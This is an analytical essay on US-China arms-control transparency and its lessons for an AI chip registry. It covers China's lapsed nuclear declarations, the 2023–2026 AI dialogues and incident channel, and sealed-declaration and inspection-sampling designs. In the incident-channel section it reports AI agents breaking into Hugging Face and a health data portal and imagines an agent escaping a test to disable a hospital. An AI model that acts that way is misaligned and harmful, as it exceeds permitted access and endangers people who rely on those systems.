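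China also makes declarations outside the nuclear field. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has filed yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention since 1988. In 1997 China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges members to declare certain chemical plants and admit inspectors. In September 2024 it offered foreign scientists the use of 12 nuclear research facilities, according to Xinhua's *China opens 12 nuclear research facilities to global scientists* (2024), though joint research is very different from inspection.

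### Taiwan and the UN arms register

Since 1992, the United Nations has run a Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their exports and imports of seven kinds of major weapons, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft. China reported to it in the early years. Then the United States began to list its arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing considers a province of China, starting in 1996 according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

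In November 1998 China pulled out and said it would not return unless the United States left Taiwan off its list (Deen, 1998, *United Nations*). The United States did not give way immediately, and its next report included 355 weapons exported to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association.

Beijing objected to the American entries because they listed Taiwan in a UN document as if it were a country. The entries gave China's rivals no information about Chinese forces, and it was already well known that the United States armed Taiwan. In September 2007, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks on China's Participation in the UN* (2007) that China would resume its reports and begin declaring its yearly military spending. The ministry explained that the American practice had stopped. China had been absent for almost nine years, and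 once it got what it wanted, it returned and offered more information than before.

A chip registry would run into the same dispute at once, because TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips in Taiwan. If each entry traced a chip back to its factory, the two governments would have to agree on what to call Taiwan. They might avoid this by naming companies and factories instead of countries. Deciding who should hand over the factory records would be harder, since Taiwan's government has no seat at the UN and Beijing does not recognise it.

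### Plutonium reports after 2017

In the late 1990s nine countries, including China and the United States, agreed to publish yearly figures for their civilian plutonium through the IAEA. China sent its last report in September 2017, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). It declared that it had held 40.9 kg at the end of 2016, about five significant quantities. By comparison, Britain reported owning 116.8 tonnes at the end of 2024.

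By March 2026 China had missed eight annual declarations to the IAEA in a row, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The United States also missed one, for 2023, but filed again the following year. China has given no public explanation. It may have let the reports lapse through oversight, since they are voluntary, but the length of the gap makes that less likely.

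A more likely reason is that honest yearly reports would show how much civilian plutonium China was accumulating, and foreign analysts would use them to estimate how many more warheads it could build. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor puts China's military plutonium at 2.9 tonnes, enough for about 725 warheads at the commonly assumed 4 kg each. The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If both estimates are right, China will need more plutonium or will have to use less in each warhead. In December 2017 it began building a fast reactor at Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian. Such reactors can produce weapons-grade plutonium while generating electricity, although China describes the project as civilian.

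China stopped publishing its plutonium figures but stayed in the safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA keeps China's data confidential. Confidentiality may explain why China kept one commitment and dropped the other, but the safeguards agreement also lets China decide which sites to open, which made it easier to keep in any case.

### Exchanges between weapons laboratories

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. He helped build its ties with Chinese weapons scientists and regrets that those ties were lost, so his account is sympathetic. It also shows how much China was once willing to reveal.

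In June 1990, five Americans visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur and several other weapons facilities at the invitation of Yang Fujia, a Chinese physicist with close links to the weapons programme. Hecker writes that the hosts knew that only two of the five were fully fledged weapons scientists. The other three worked in foreign intelligence analysis. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that what American visitors learned about the depth and geology of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of China's weapons more precisely.

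China did not get equal access in return. In 1994, Chinese weapons officials asked to see the American test site in Nevada, and the US Energy Department refused. In Hecker's view, the Chinese scientists were more interested in how American laboratories were organised and trained people than in details of particular weapons. They also wanted help with nuclear security.

A formal exchange programme followed in July 1994. The scientists hoped to work together on basic physics, but the State Department confined the programme to topics such as arms control and the protection of nuclear material. Six American agencies supervised it. The most important joint project was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how to guard and account for nuclear material.

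The programme collapsed the following year. In May 1999, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88, an advanced submarine-launched design, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Two days later a Chinese spokesman denied that China had ever stolen nuclear secrets, the Arms Control Association reported.

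There was strong evidence that some spying had occurred, but much weaker evidence that the exchanges were to blame. An official US panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah had concluded in April that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage. The panel thought China had probably used the information to guide its own designs, not to copy American ones. It also advised the government against ending scientific contacts. Hecker says nobody has ever proved the theft took place at Los Alamos, and the CIA had received evidence of it in 1995, two years before the joint projects began. The Cox Report also suggested that scientists were meeting without supervision. Di Capua (1999), writing from the Livermore weapons laboratory, disputed this in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*. The abstract of *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical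 exchange program* describes elaborate controls from the beginning.

American agencies and Congress then discouraged contact, and China cut all ties with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, wrote that Washington was willing to resume contact. General Qian Shaojun, who led China's weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial".

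The weapons scientist Hu Side later explained to Hecker that Qian had a personal reason to insist. Chinese media had spread the report's accusations, and many people in China, including some of the scientists' relatives, came to believe that the country's celebrated bomb designers owed their success to theft. No later US administration supplied the wording, and the exchange between weapons laboratories never resumed. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still urging the two governments to restart it with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

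Cooperation with China's civilian institutes did recover. American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material near the 2008 Olympic venues. Hecker resumed work with Hu and his colleagues after moving to Stanford University, because China had never cut off contact with American academics.

A chip registry could fail the same way. If investigators discovered that someone had stolen chip designs or model weights from a listed company, politicians might blame the registry before anyone knew how the theft happened. Good records of who had seen each entry would help to answer the charge but might not save the registry, just as Di Capua's defence of the laboratory controls did not save the exchanges.

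### The suspended arms talks

On 6 November 2023, American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years. Washington proposed another round, but China refused in July 2024, and Lin Jian of the Foreign Ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). He said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for talks (DW, 2024, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*).

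US arms sales to Taiwan may not have been the whole reason China suspended the talks. The United States had been selling arms to Taiwan for decades, including when China agreed to the 2023 meeting. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, points out that both official and unofficial talks had produced disappointing results. If Beijing thought it was getting nothing from the talks, it would lose little by ending them in protest over Taiwan.

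### The argument over opacity

Chinese officials and scholars have long defended their country's secrecy as a protection for the weaker side. Suppose a country has 20 missiles and an attacker knows where all of them are. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95^20, or 36%, and some leaders might take that risk. If the attacker has failed to locate even two or three of the missiles, it has to expect retaliation. Uncertainty about the total also helps, because an attacker that has found 20 missiles cannot be sure there are no more.

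China's second argument is that governments should make their intentions clear before they discuss numbers, because a count of warheads means little unless others know what a government plans to do with them. China has pledged since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and in July 2024 it proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers negotiate a treaty on no first use. The United States has never made such a pledge. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes China's weapons as a means of self-defence and calls their use in war unrealistic and extremely dangerous.

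Beijing also suspects that powerful countries use arms control to keep their military advantage. China's 1998 defence white paper, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control and Disarmament*, accuses a few countries of seeking "absolute security and military superiority" while pressing developing countries to disarm.

American officials reply that China can no longer cite weakness as a reason for secrecy. The US Defense Department estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. In 2021 independent researchers found about 300 new missile silos in commercial satellite images. By the arithmetic above, an attacker would have about 1 chance in 29,000 of destroying all 200 missiles at known sites, so a country with that many has much less need to hide them. American officials also believe that nobody can verify a pledge not to use nuclear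 weapons first, and that a leader could abandon it within an hour.

The growth of China's arsenal weakens the argument for secrecy, though less than American officials suggest. China has about 15% as many warheads as either the United States or Russia, and the far larger American force could send several warheads at each silo. American missile defences, if they improved, might then stop some of the missiles China had left to fire back. But China could publish an approximate total without revealing any locations, so its refusal to do even that is hard to justify by the risk of attack alone.

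Neither government had changed its position much by late 2026. Washington had let New START expire partly because the treaty left out China, and Beijing still said that countries with much larger arsenals should cut theirs first. The dialogue promised at the Shenzhen summit did not commit China to declare anything.

### Which breaks a registry could avoid

| What China stopped | Most likely cause | What might have prevented it |
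|---|---|---|
| Reports to the UN arms register, 1998–2007 | American entries for Taiwan | An agreed way of listing Taiwan |
| Plutonium reports, since 2017 | Probably what the figures would reveal | Confidential reports, perhaps |
| Laboratory exchanges, since 1999 | Accusations of spying at American laboratories | A political defence of the programme in Washington |
| Arms control talks, 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan, and perhaps poor results | Something Beijing wanted from the talks |

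Only the plutonium case suggests that China withdrew because its own declaration revealed too much, and it is the one case Beijing has not explained. China gave Taiwan as its reason in two of the others. A registry's designers can limit what each entry reveals, but they have no influence over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the next large sale could end Chinese reporting regardless of what the registry contained.

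All four arrangements were also voluntary, so China could leave them without breaking a treaty. By contrast, it has kept its binding safeguards agreement since 1989, through the Cox affair and several crises over Taiwan. A registry with a legal basis might therefore last longer than an informal exchange. The evidence for this is limited, because the safeguards agreement requires so little of China that it has had few reasons to leave, and Russia suspended New START, a binding treaty that required much more.

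China's argument for nuclear secrecy applies only partly to AI chips. China trails the United States in chips, as it does in nuclear weapons, and accurate totals would reveal the size of the gap. But a hidden data centre does not deter an attack as a hidden missile does, because nobody can retaliate with it, so secrecy about chips protects China mainly from sanctions and sabotage. China's demand for clear intentions applies more readily to chips, because Beijing could not learn from a count of American chips how Washington meant to use them.

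The nuclear record also gives little reason to hope that China will become more open about its chips as Huawei makes more of them. China's arsenal roughly tripled while its plutonium reports were missing. Growing strength did not make China more open in those years, though it may not have caused the secrecy, since relations with Washington also worsened.

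## What Washington and Beijing have agreed to share about AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. Neither promise requires them to declare chips or data centres. The two governments took almost three years to reach this agreement, and for most of that time they held no official talks on AI.

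### From Woodside to Shenzhen

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | What each side must tell the other |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | A decision to hold talks on AI risks | Nothing |
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | A statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A decision to hold talks between governments | Nothing |
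| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | News of incidents, in a form still undecided |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken support for "guardrails" and human control | Nothing announced |

The Woodside summit took place in the same month as the nuclear talks that China later suspended. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed convinced that Washington and Beijing needed an emergency line for AI. The summit led to the talks in Geneva, where the American delegation wanted to discuss AI systems that might escape human control. Four people who attended said the Chinese side treated this as an academic worry and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

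Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, says that Beijing sees any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". The suspicion is understandable, because an American proposal to limit AI could look like an extension of the chip controls.

A Chinese account of the Geneva meeting is blander. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) writes that the meeting covered AI risks, global governance and "issues of mutual concern", which could include export controls. Sun also says that the meeting made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments. But as of September 2026, they had held no official AI dialogue since Geneva, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

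The leaders agreed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. The agreement didn't require them to share any information. Each government only said how it would run its own forces, and neither could check whether the other was doing what it said.

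Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks. He says the administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing with its skill at breaking into computer systems.

After President Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the leaders had decided to open talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. Domestic politics may explain the omission. Before the trip, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles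 Times that formal AI talks with China had almost no support among American policymakers.

By September Washington was willing to announce the talks. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) cites two sources who described them as the first official talks of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* (Global Times) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the talks under the arrangements for trade negotiations. The two men had held a first session by 28 September and planned another before the end of November.

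Putting trade negotiators in charge could make it harder to keep export controls out of talks on AI risks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises the governments to keep any talks on export controls separate, so that experts can exchange research on AI risks without bargaining over each item. But Bessent's department helped draft the chip rule that Washington issued three days before the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If the Chinese side wants to bring up export controls again, Bessent is in a position to discuss them.

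### What would count as an incident

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the nearly identical sentences that the two governments published about the September agreement. Both texts establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promise a bilateral channel for incidents. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and says both leaders agreed to use it, while the Chinese text uses "AI". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

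Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. It is also unclear what each side would put in a notice, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), Bessent presented the idea as a way to increase transparency between the two leading AI powers.

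Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for a notice is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. In July 2026, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

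If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and disabled a Shanghai hospital's computers, a warning would have to pass through several stages.

1. The company notices what has happened and tells the US government. Triolo says that each country first needs a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise a company might say nothing, and its government would have nothing to pass on.
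2. American officials compare the incident with a threshold that the two countries have agreed. They have not announced one.
3. Someone sends the notice to Beijing. The governments have not named the offices responsible. Triolo thinks they will need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.
4. Chinese officials decide how far up to send it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both leaders.

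The governments would also have to decide whether the channel covers deliberate attacks. Sisson includes them, along with accidents during research. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* would leave out hostile acts attributed to a state and limit the channel to shared risks, such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and misuse by criminals or terrorists. Neither government will report its own cyberattacks, so this limit makes sense in principle. But the officials in Shanghai would most need to hear from Washington at the start, when they could not yet tell whether they were dealing with an accident or an attack.

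Under Logogram's proposal, the notices would be voluntary and contain only technical information about the incident. A notice might still include information about hardware. Stopping a runaway agent requires finding the computers it is running on, so Beijing would want to know which cloud company was hosting the agent and whether the company had cut it off. An honest answer might identify one data centre on one day. A site-level registry would need the same information about every large data centre, even those that had no incidents.

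Separately, the two armed forces agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

### Guardrails without a definition

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the White House the next day, he called them "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would restrict or when the governments would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

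Bessent was more specific. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the leaders agreed that a human must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be free to launch major military operations by itself. If Beijing confirms this, the agreement would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. In China's account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asks for closer coordination against AI safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control, but makes no specific military commitment.

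The AI passages that the two governments published in May and September do not mention chips, data centres or a registry. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting also did not mention AI chips, and that the White House had published no account by 20 November. Trump said that day that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", would accept selling it none, and would not let American companies build data centres abroad.

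The leaders were due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting that year. Tariffs were the main unfinished business.

### Washington's reasons

Bessent explained the American position to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. But he warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

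Test methods are a good place to start, since a government can describe how it tests a model for dangerous behaviour without revealing how many chips trained it. In September Bessent had listed other possible subjects, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside any government's control (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). These are dangers to both countries that come from neither government.

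Trump has been less enthusiastic about limits. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and claimed that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. By November he had accepted some kind of guardrails but still promised to block strong regulation. His stated aim had not changed. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him as saying "Whoever wins SI wins".

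Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has stated the clearest limit. Stan quotes him as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control". An international agency that kept a list of American data centres would almost certainly count as such a scheme. A registry run by the two governments alone might avoid this objection, but it would not remove the worry that Beijing would use the registry's entries.

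Many Americans also doubt that Beijing would negotiate honestly. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that China's apparent lack of interest in the most advanced AI was due to a shortage of computing power, which its leading laboratories acknowledged, rather than a strategy. The paper describes an American fear that China will use the fact that it is behind the United States to win concessions, as many in Washington think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described a common worry that China's talk of practical applications might be a cover for an advanced programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

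An incident channel would not help settle that argument, because a secret programme that had no accidents would not trigger any notices. A list of China's chips would settle much of it if inspectors could verify that the list was complete. The Americans who most distrust Beijing therefore have a reason to want a registry, though few of them would offer to list American chips in return.

### Beijing's reasons

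Guo said in May that China and the United States, as the two leading AI powers, needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. In September he called the dialogue an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone, and said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. Beijing thus describes the dialogue as part of something wider, which Kratsios says it must not become. If Beijing proposed placing a registry with the UN and Washington refused, each could blame the other.

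China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls on countries to share information about AI safety risks and develop emergency responses. A channel for sharing information about AI incidents fits this well. The plan also calls on countries to build computing power and data centres and agree common standards for them, but it does not ask them to declare either.

Beijing's willingness to share has limits too. The Chinese security scholar Liu Chong has argued that the two sides can cooperate without sharing core technology or model parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A count of chips is neither, but "core technology" is vague, and Chinese officials could easily stretch it to cover Huawei's production of Ascend chips.

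Many in China also distrust Washington's motives for talking. In September, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Remler's account of Chinese laboratories near despair. They also expected more American controls, which came within two months. Fudan University scholars had noted earlier that the May summit did nothing to reduce pressure in Washington for tighter chip controls. They cite a White House memorandum accusing groups, mainly Chinese ones, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by training new ones on their outputs.

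China can answer that the most dangerous AI systems are American. American companies are racing to build AI that can match people at any intellectual task, while Beijing has steered its companies towards practical uses such as manufacturing and robotics. On this view, Washington is asking for help with a danger its own industry is creating, without offering chips in exchange.

### Amodei's proposal to cooperate and keep the controls

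In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on how fast to advance, and global cooperation. He also wants the United States to keep its chip controls.

It is hard to see why Beijing would agree to slow down while the controls continued, since it would give up speed and remain short of chips. After the Shenzhen summit, Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage. His description fits Amodei's position as well as Bessent's, since Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

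Amodei had defended denying chips to China in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), arguing that it gives democracies a few years' lead, which they can use to build AI more carefully. In the race models, a large and visible lead makes the leader more cautious, which supports part of his argument. A company is also more likely to accept a slowdown if it is confident that no Chinese rival will overtake it.

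But this argument explains why Americans could safely slow down, and it gives China very little reason to help. The controls also make Beijing less willing to declare its chips. China might still cooperate on incidents for its own safety, since a runaway American AI agent could damage Chinese hospitals or banks even if China owned few chips.

### Could incident notices lead to a registry?

Some hope that small exchanges will build the trust needed for larger ones. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Under the Brookings proposal, the two countries would begin with regular exchanges among technical experts and consider firm limits only after confidence had grown. Washington and Moscow followed roughly this order, setting up an emergency hotline in 1963, years before their first agreements on missiles. But the hotline did not cause those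 agreements, and other rivals have had hotlines for years without exchanging lists of weapons.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who formerly worked at the National Security Council, is more doubtful. He thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a reason to protect its advantages. McGuire still thinks the talks are useful for helping both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

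The Shenzhen summit fits his view better. The experts VOA interviewed beforehand had set a low standard for success, which was a first exchange of information about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks. In their public remarks afterwards, the leaders offered general principles and gave no sign of such an exchange. But two months is a short time to judge by, and officials could share this kind of information without announcing it.

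The features that would help the channel survive would also make it less likely to grow. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend copying the maritime safety talks that the American and Chinese militaries have held since 1998. They conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides find them useful. Even so, China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A channel that began to collect facts about data centres would no longer be narrow, and it would give Beijing more to withhold in the next dispute over Taiwan.

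Incident notices could last because they reveal so little, as missile-launch notices did after New START's data exchange stopped. But they would then contain almost nothing that a registry needs.

They could help more indirectly. Triolo's first requirement, that companies report serious incidents to their own governments, would give each government an office that AI companies had to answer to and staff who knew their counterparts abroad, both of which a registry would need. The American office could later also ask companies where their chips are, although Congress would probably have to give it that power.

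## Registry designs that disclose less

Notices about AI incidents would reveal too little to support limits on AI, and an open list of every chip would reveal more than either government is likely to accept. Researchers have proposed several designs that restrict who can see an entry or when they can see it, and the table compares five of them.

| Design | What a rival learns | What inspectors can check | Likely objectors |
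|---|---|---|---|
| National totals | One figure for each country | Very little, unless factories open their records | Beijing, because the totals show how far behind it is |
| Sealed declarations | The entries opened for inspection | Whether those entries are true | Anyone who doubts that the list is complete |
| Chip-level register at an international body | Summaries, if the body keeps its files secret | Individual chips, by serial number | Washington, which rejects global control of AI |
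| Allied register | Little, if the allies keep it to themselves | Chips from allied factories | Beijing, and importers that fear losing supplies |
| US–China treaty | Nearly everything about sites with more than 16 H100s | Stocks and use, continuously | Cloud companies, and officials who want to keep the American lead |

### National totals

Companies would object least to national totals, because nobody could pick out one firm's chips from the American figure. The Chinese figure would be easier to break down into foreign and domestic supply. Suppose Beijing declared 2 million H100-equivalents one year and 2.7 million the next, and had retired none. If Washington knew that 200,000 of the new ones had come from abroad, it could conclude that Huawei and smaller Chinese makers had supplied the other 500,000.

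China could disclose less by rounding its total chip count to the nearest million, but rounding would also hide a secret cluster of several hundred thousand chips. Even an exact total would be hard to disprove, like a bare count of missiles.

### How a sealed declaration works

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a way for a state to declare its nuclear weapons in full at the start and reveal the declaration piece by piece. A 2005 National Academies report, cited in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), suggested that treaty partners exchange coded lists of their whole nuclear stockpiles and open them gradually.

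For data centres, the procedure could run as follows.

1. The government lists its sites. Each entry gives the place, the operator, the type of chip and the number of chips.
2. It adds a long random number to each entry. In the nuclear design the inspectors supply a second random number, which proves that the entry is fresh.
3. It puts each entry through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the text, or to find another text that gives the same code.
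4. It publishes the codes and keeps the entries.
5. The two sides choose some entries for inspection.
6. The government hands over the text and random numbers for those entries. The inspectors recompute the codes, confirm that they match the published ones, and visit the sites to count the chips.

Without the random number, a rival could discover the hashed data by guessing. For 1,000 possible places, 200,000 possible chip counts and 10 types of chip, there are 2 billion combinations, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes. A 256-bit random number makes this guessing infeasible.

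Publishing the codes also stops the government from rewriting its list. If it declared 50,000 chips at a site in January and secretly moved 20,000 of them in March, the January code would still commit it to 50,000.

Each government might suspect that the other's experts knew of a weakness in the hash function. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* combines an American and a Russian standard so that neither side has to rely on a single standard. Washington and Beijing could do the same with an American standard and China's SM3.

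An entry can also have layers. In the design by Philippe and colleagues, the first layer contains some plain information and the code for the second layer, which stays sealed. For a data centre, the first layer might name the operator and the second might give the number of chips.

Some designs store each entry at a point in a tree of codes that corresponds to the site's location. The government hashes neighbouring codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single code at the top represents the whole list. Dividing China into squares a kilometre across would produce about 9.6 million entries, including blank ones for squares without a site. Beijing could prove what it had entered for any one square by releasing that entry and 24 codes from the tree.

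This would help with suspicious buildings. Philippe and colleagues apply the method to North Korea, which could prove whether its sealed list included a suspicious site. If the site was on the list, inspectors could check the details later. If it wasn't, they would make a special visit to confirm that nothing forbidden was happening there.

Public random numbers could decide which other sites to inspect. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state without a treaty partner could limit its silo-based missiles. The state makes a coded declaration, and public random numbers determine which silos it must open to show satellites that they are empty. Neither the state nor its rival can control the choice. In a chip registry, random selection would prevent the host from keeping inspectors away from sites it would rather not show, and a rival from using inspections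 to study the sites it would most like to attack. The registry would still need on-site visits, because satellites can see into an open silo but not into a server.

Sealing entries slows disclosure but does not stop it. If inspectors opened 40 of 200 entries at random each year, they would have seen about half the list after three years (1 − 0.8³) and two-thirds after five. An opened entry could still lead to sanctions.

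### What 40 inspections can find

Suppose a government declares 200 sites, and four of the entries are false because some of the chips have gone elsewhere. Inspectors visit 40 sites at random. They miss the deception only if all four false entries are among the 160 sites they don't visit:

(160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × (157/197) ≈ 0.41

They therefore have about a 59% chance of finding at least one false entry. With 18 visits, the yearly limit under New START, the chance would be 32%. They would need 105 visits to reach 95%. If the entries stayed false, a second year with 40 new random visits would raise the chance from 59% to 83%.

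A 59% chance of being caught may be enough to deter cheating. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate Coe and Vaynman's model, deterring a state with much to gain required monitoring that caught 56% of attempts to cheat. The rival would see only 40 of the 200 entries in a year, but every false entry would risk exposure.

Checking the chips at a site is easier than arranging the visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the official record. If a tenth of the listed chips were missing, a random sample of 30 from the list would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip.

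Listing small sites would make false entries much harder to find through random inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about enough for 100 H100s. Most of these probably hold few AI chips. But if a registry had to list 20,000 sites and four entries were false, 40 random visits would have less than a 1% chance of finding one. Inspectors would have to visit the largest sites more often, or governments would have to gather small clusters into fewer buildings.

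Sampling can test whether a registry's entries are true, but not whether the list is complete. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, note that inspectors of a nuclear stockpile would have to confirm both. A government that can hide a data centre has little reason to declare it falsely, since it can leave it out.

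### Counting the chips that are missing

To find out whether a list is complete, inspectors can start from the factories:

unexplained chips = chips produced − losses and retirements − chips declared

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million chips. If that were the number produced, and owners had lost or retired 400,000 and declared 19.6 million, then 200,000 would be unaccounted for. Those chips could be in secret data centres. But a 1% error in the production figure would also be about 200,000, so they might never have existed.

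The same margin could conceal two 100,000-chip clusters. By the earlier calculation, either cluster could break the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about seven hours.

Unlike nuclear material accounting, a chip count goes wrong mainly because records are missing or false. Broken chips are a weak point, because an owner could claim that working chips had failed and move them elsewhere. At the 0.45% annual failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald found in one fleet, owners would replace about 91,000 of the 20.2 million chips each year. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip therefore counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

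The calculation also needs production records from both Taiwan and China. Beijing would need TSMC's figures to tell whether American companies had declared everything they received, and Washington would need figures from the factories that make Huawei's Ascend chips to tell how many chips China should have.

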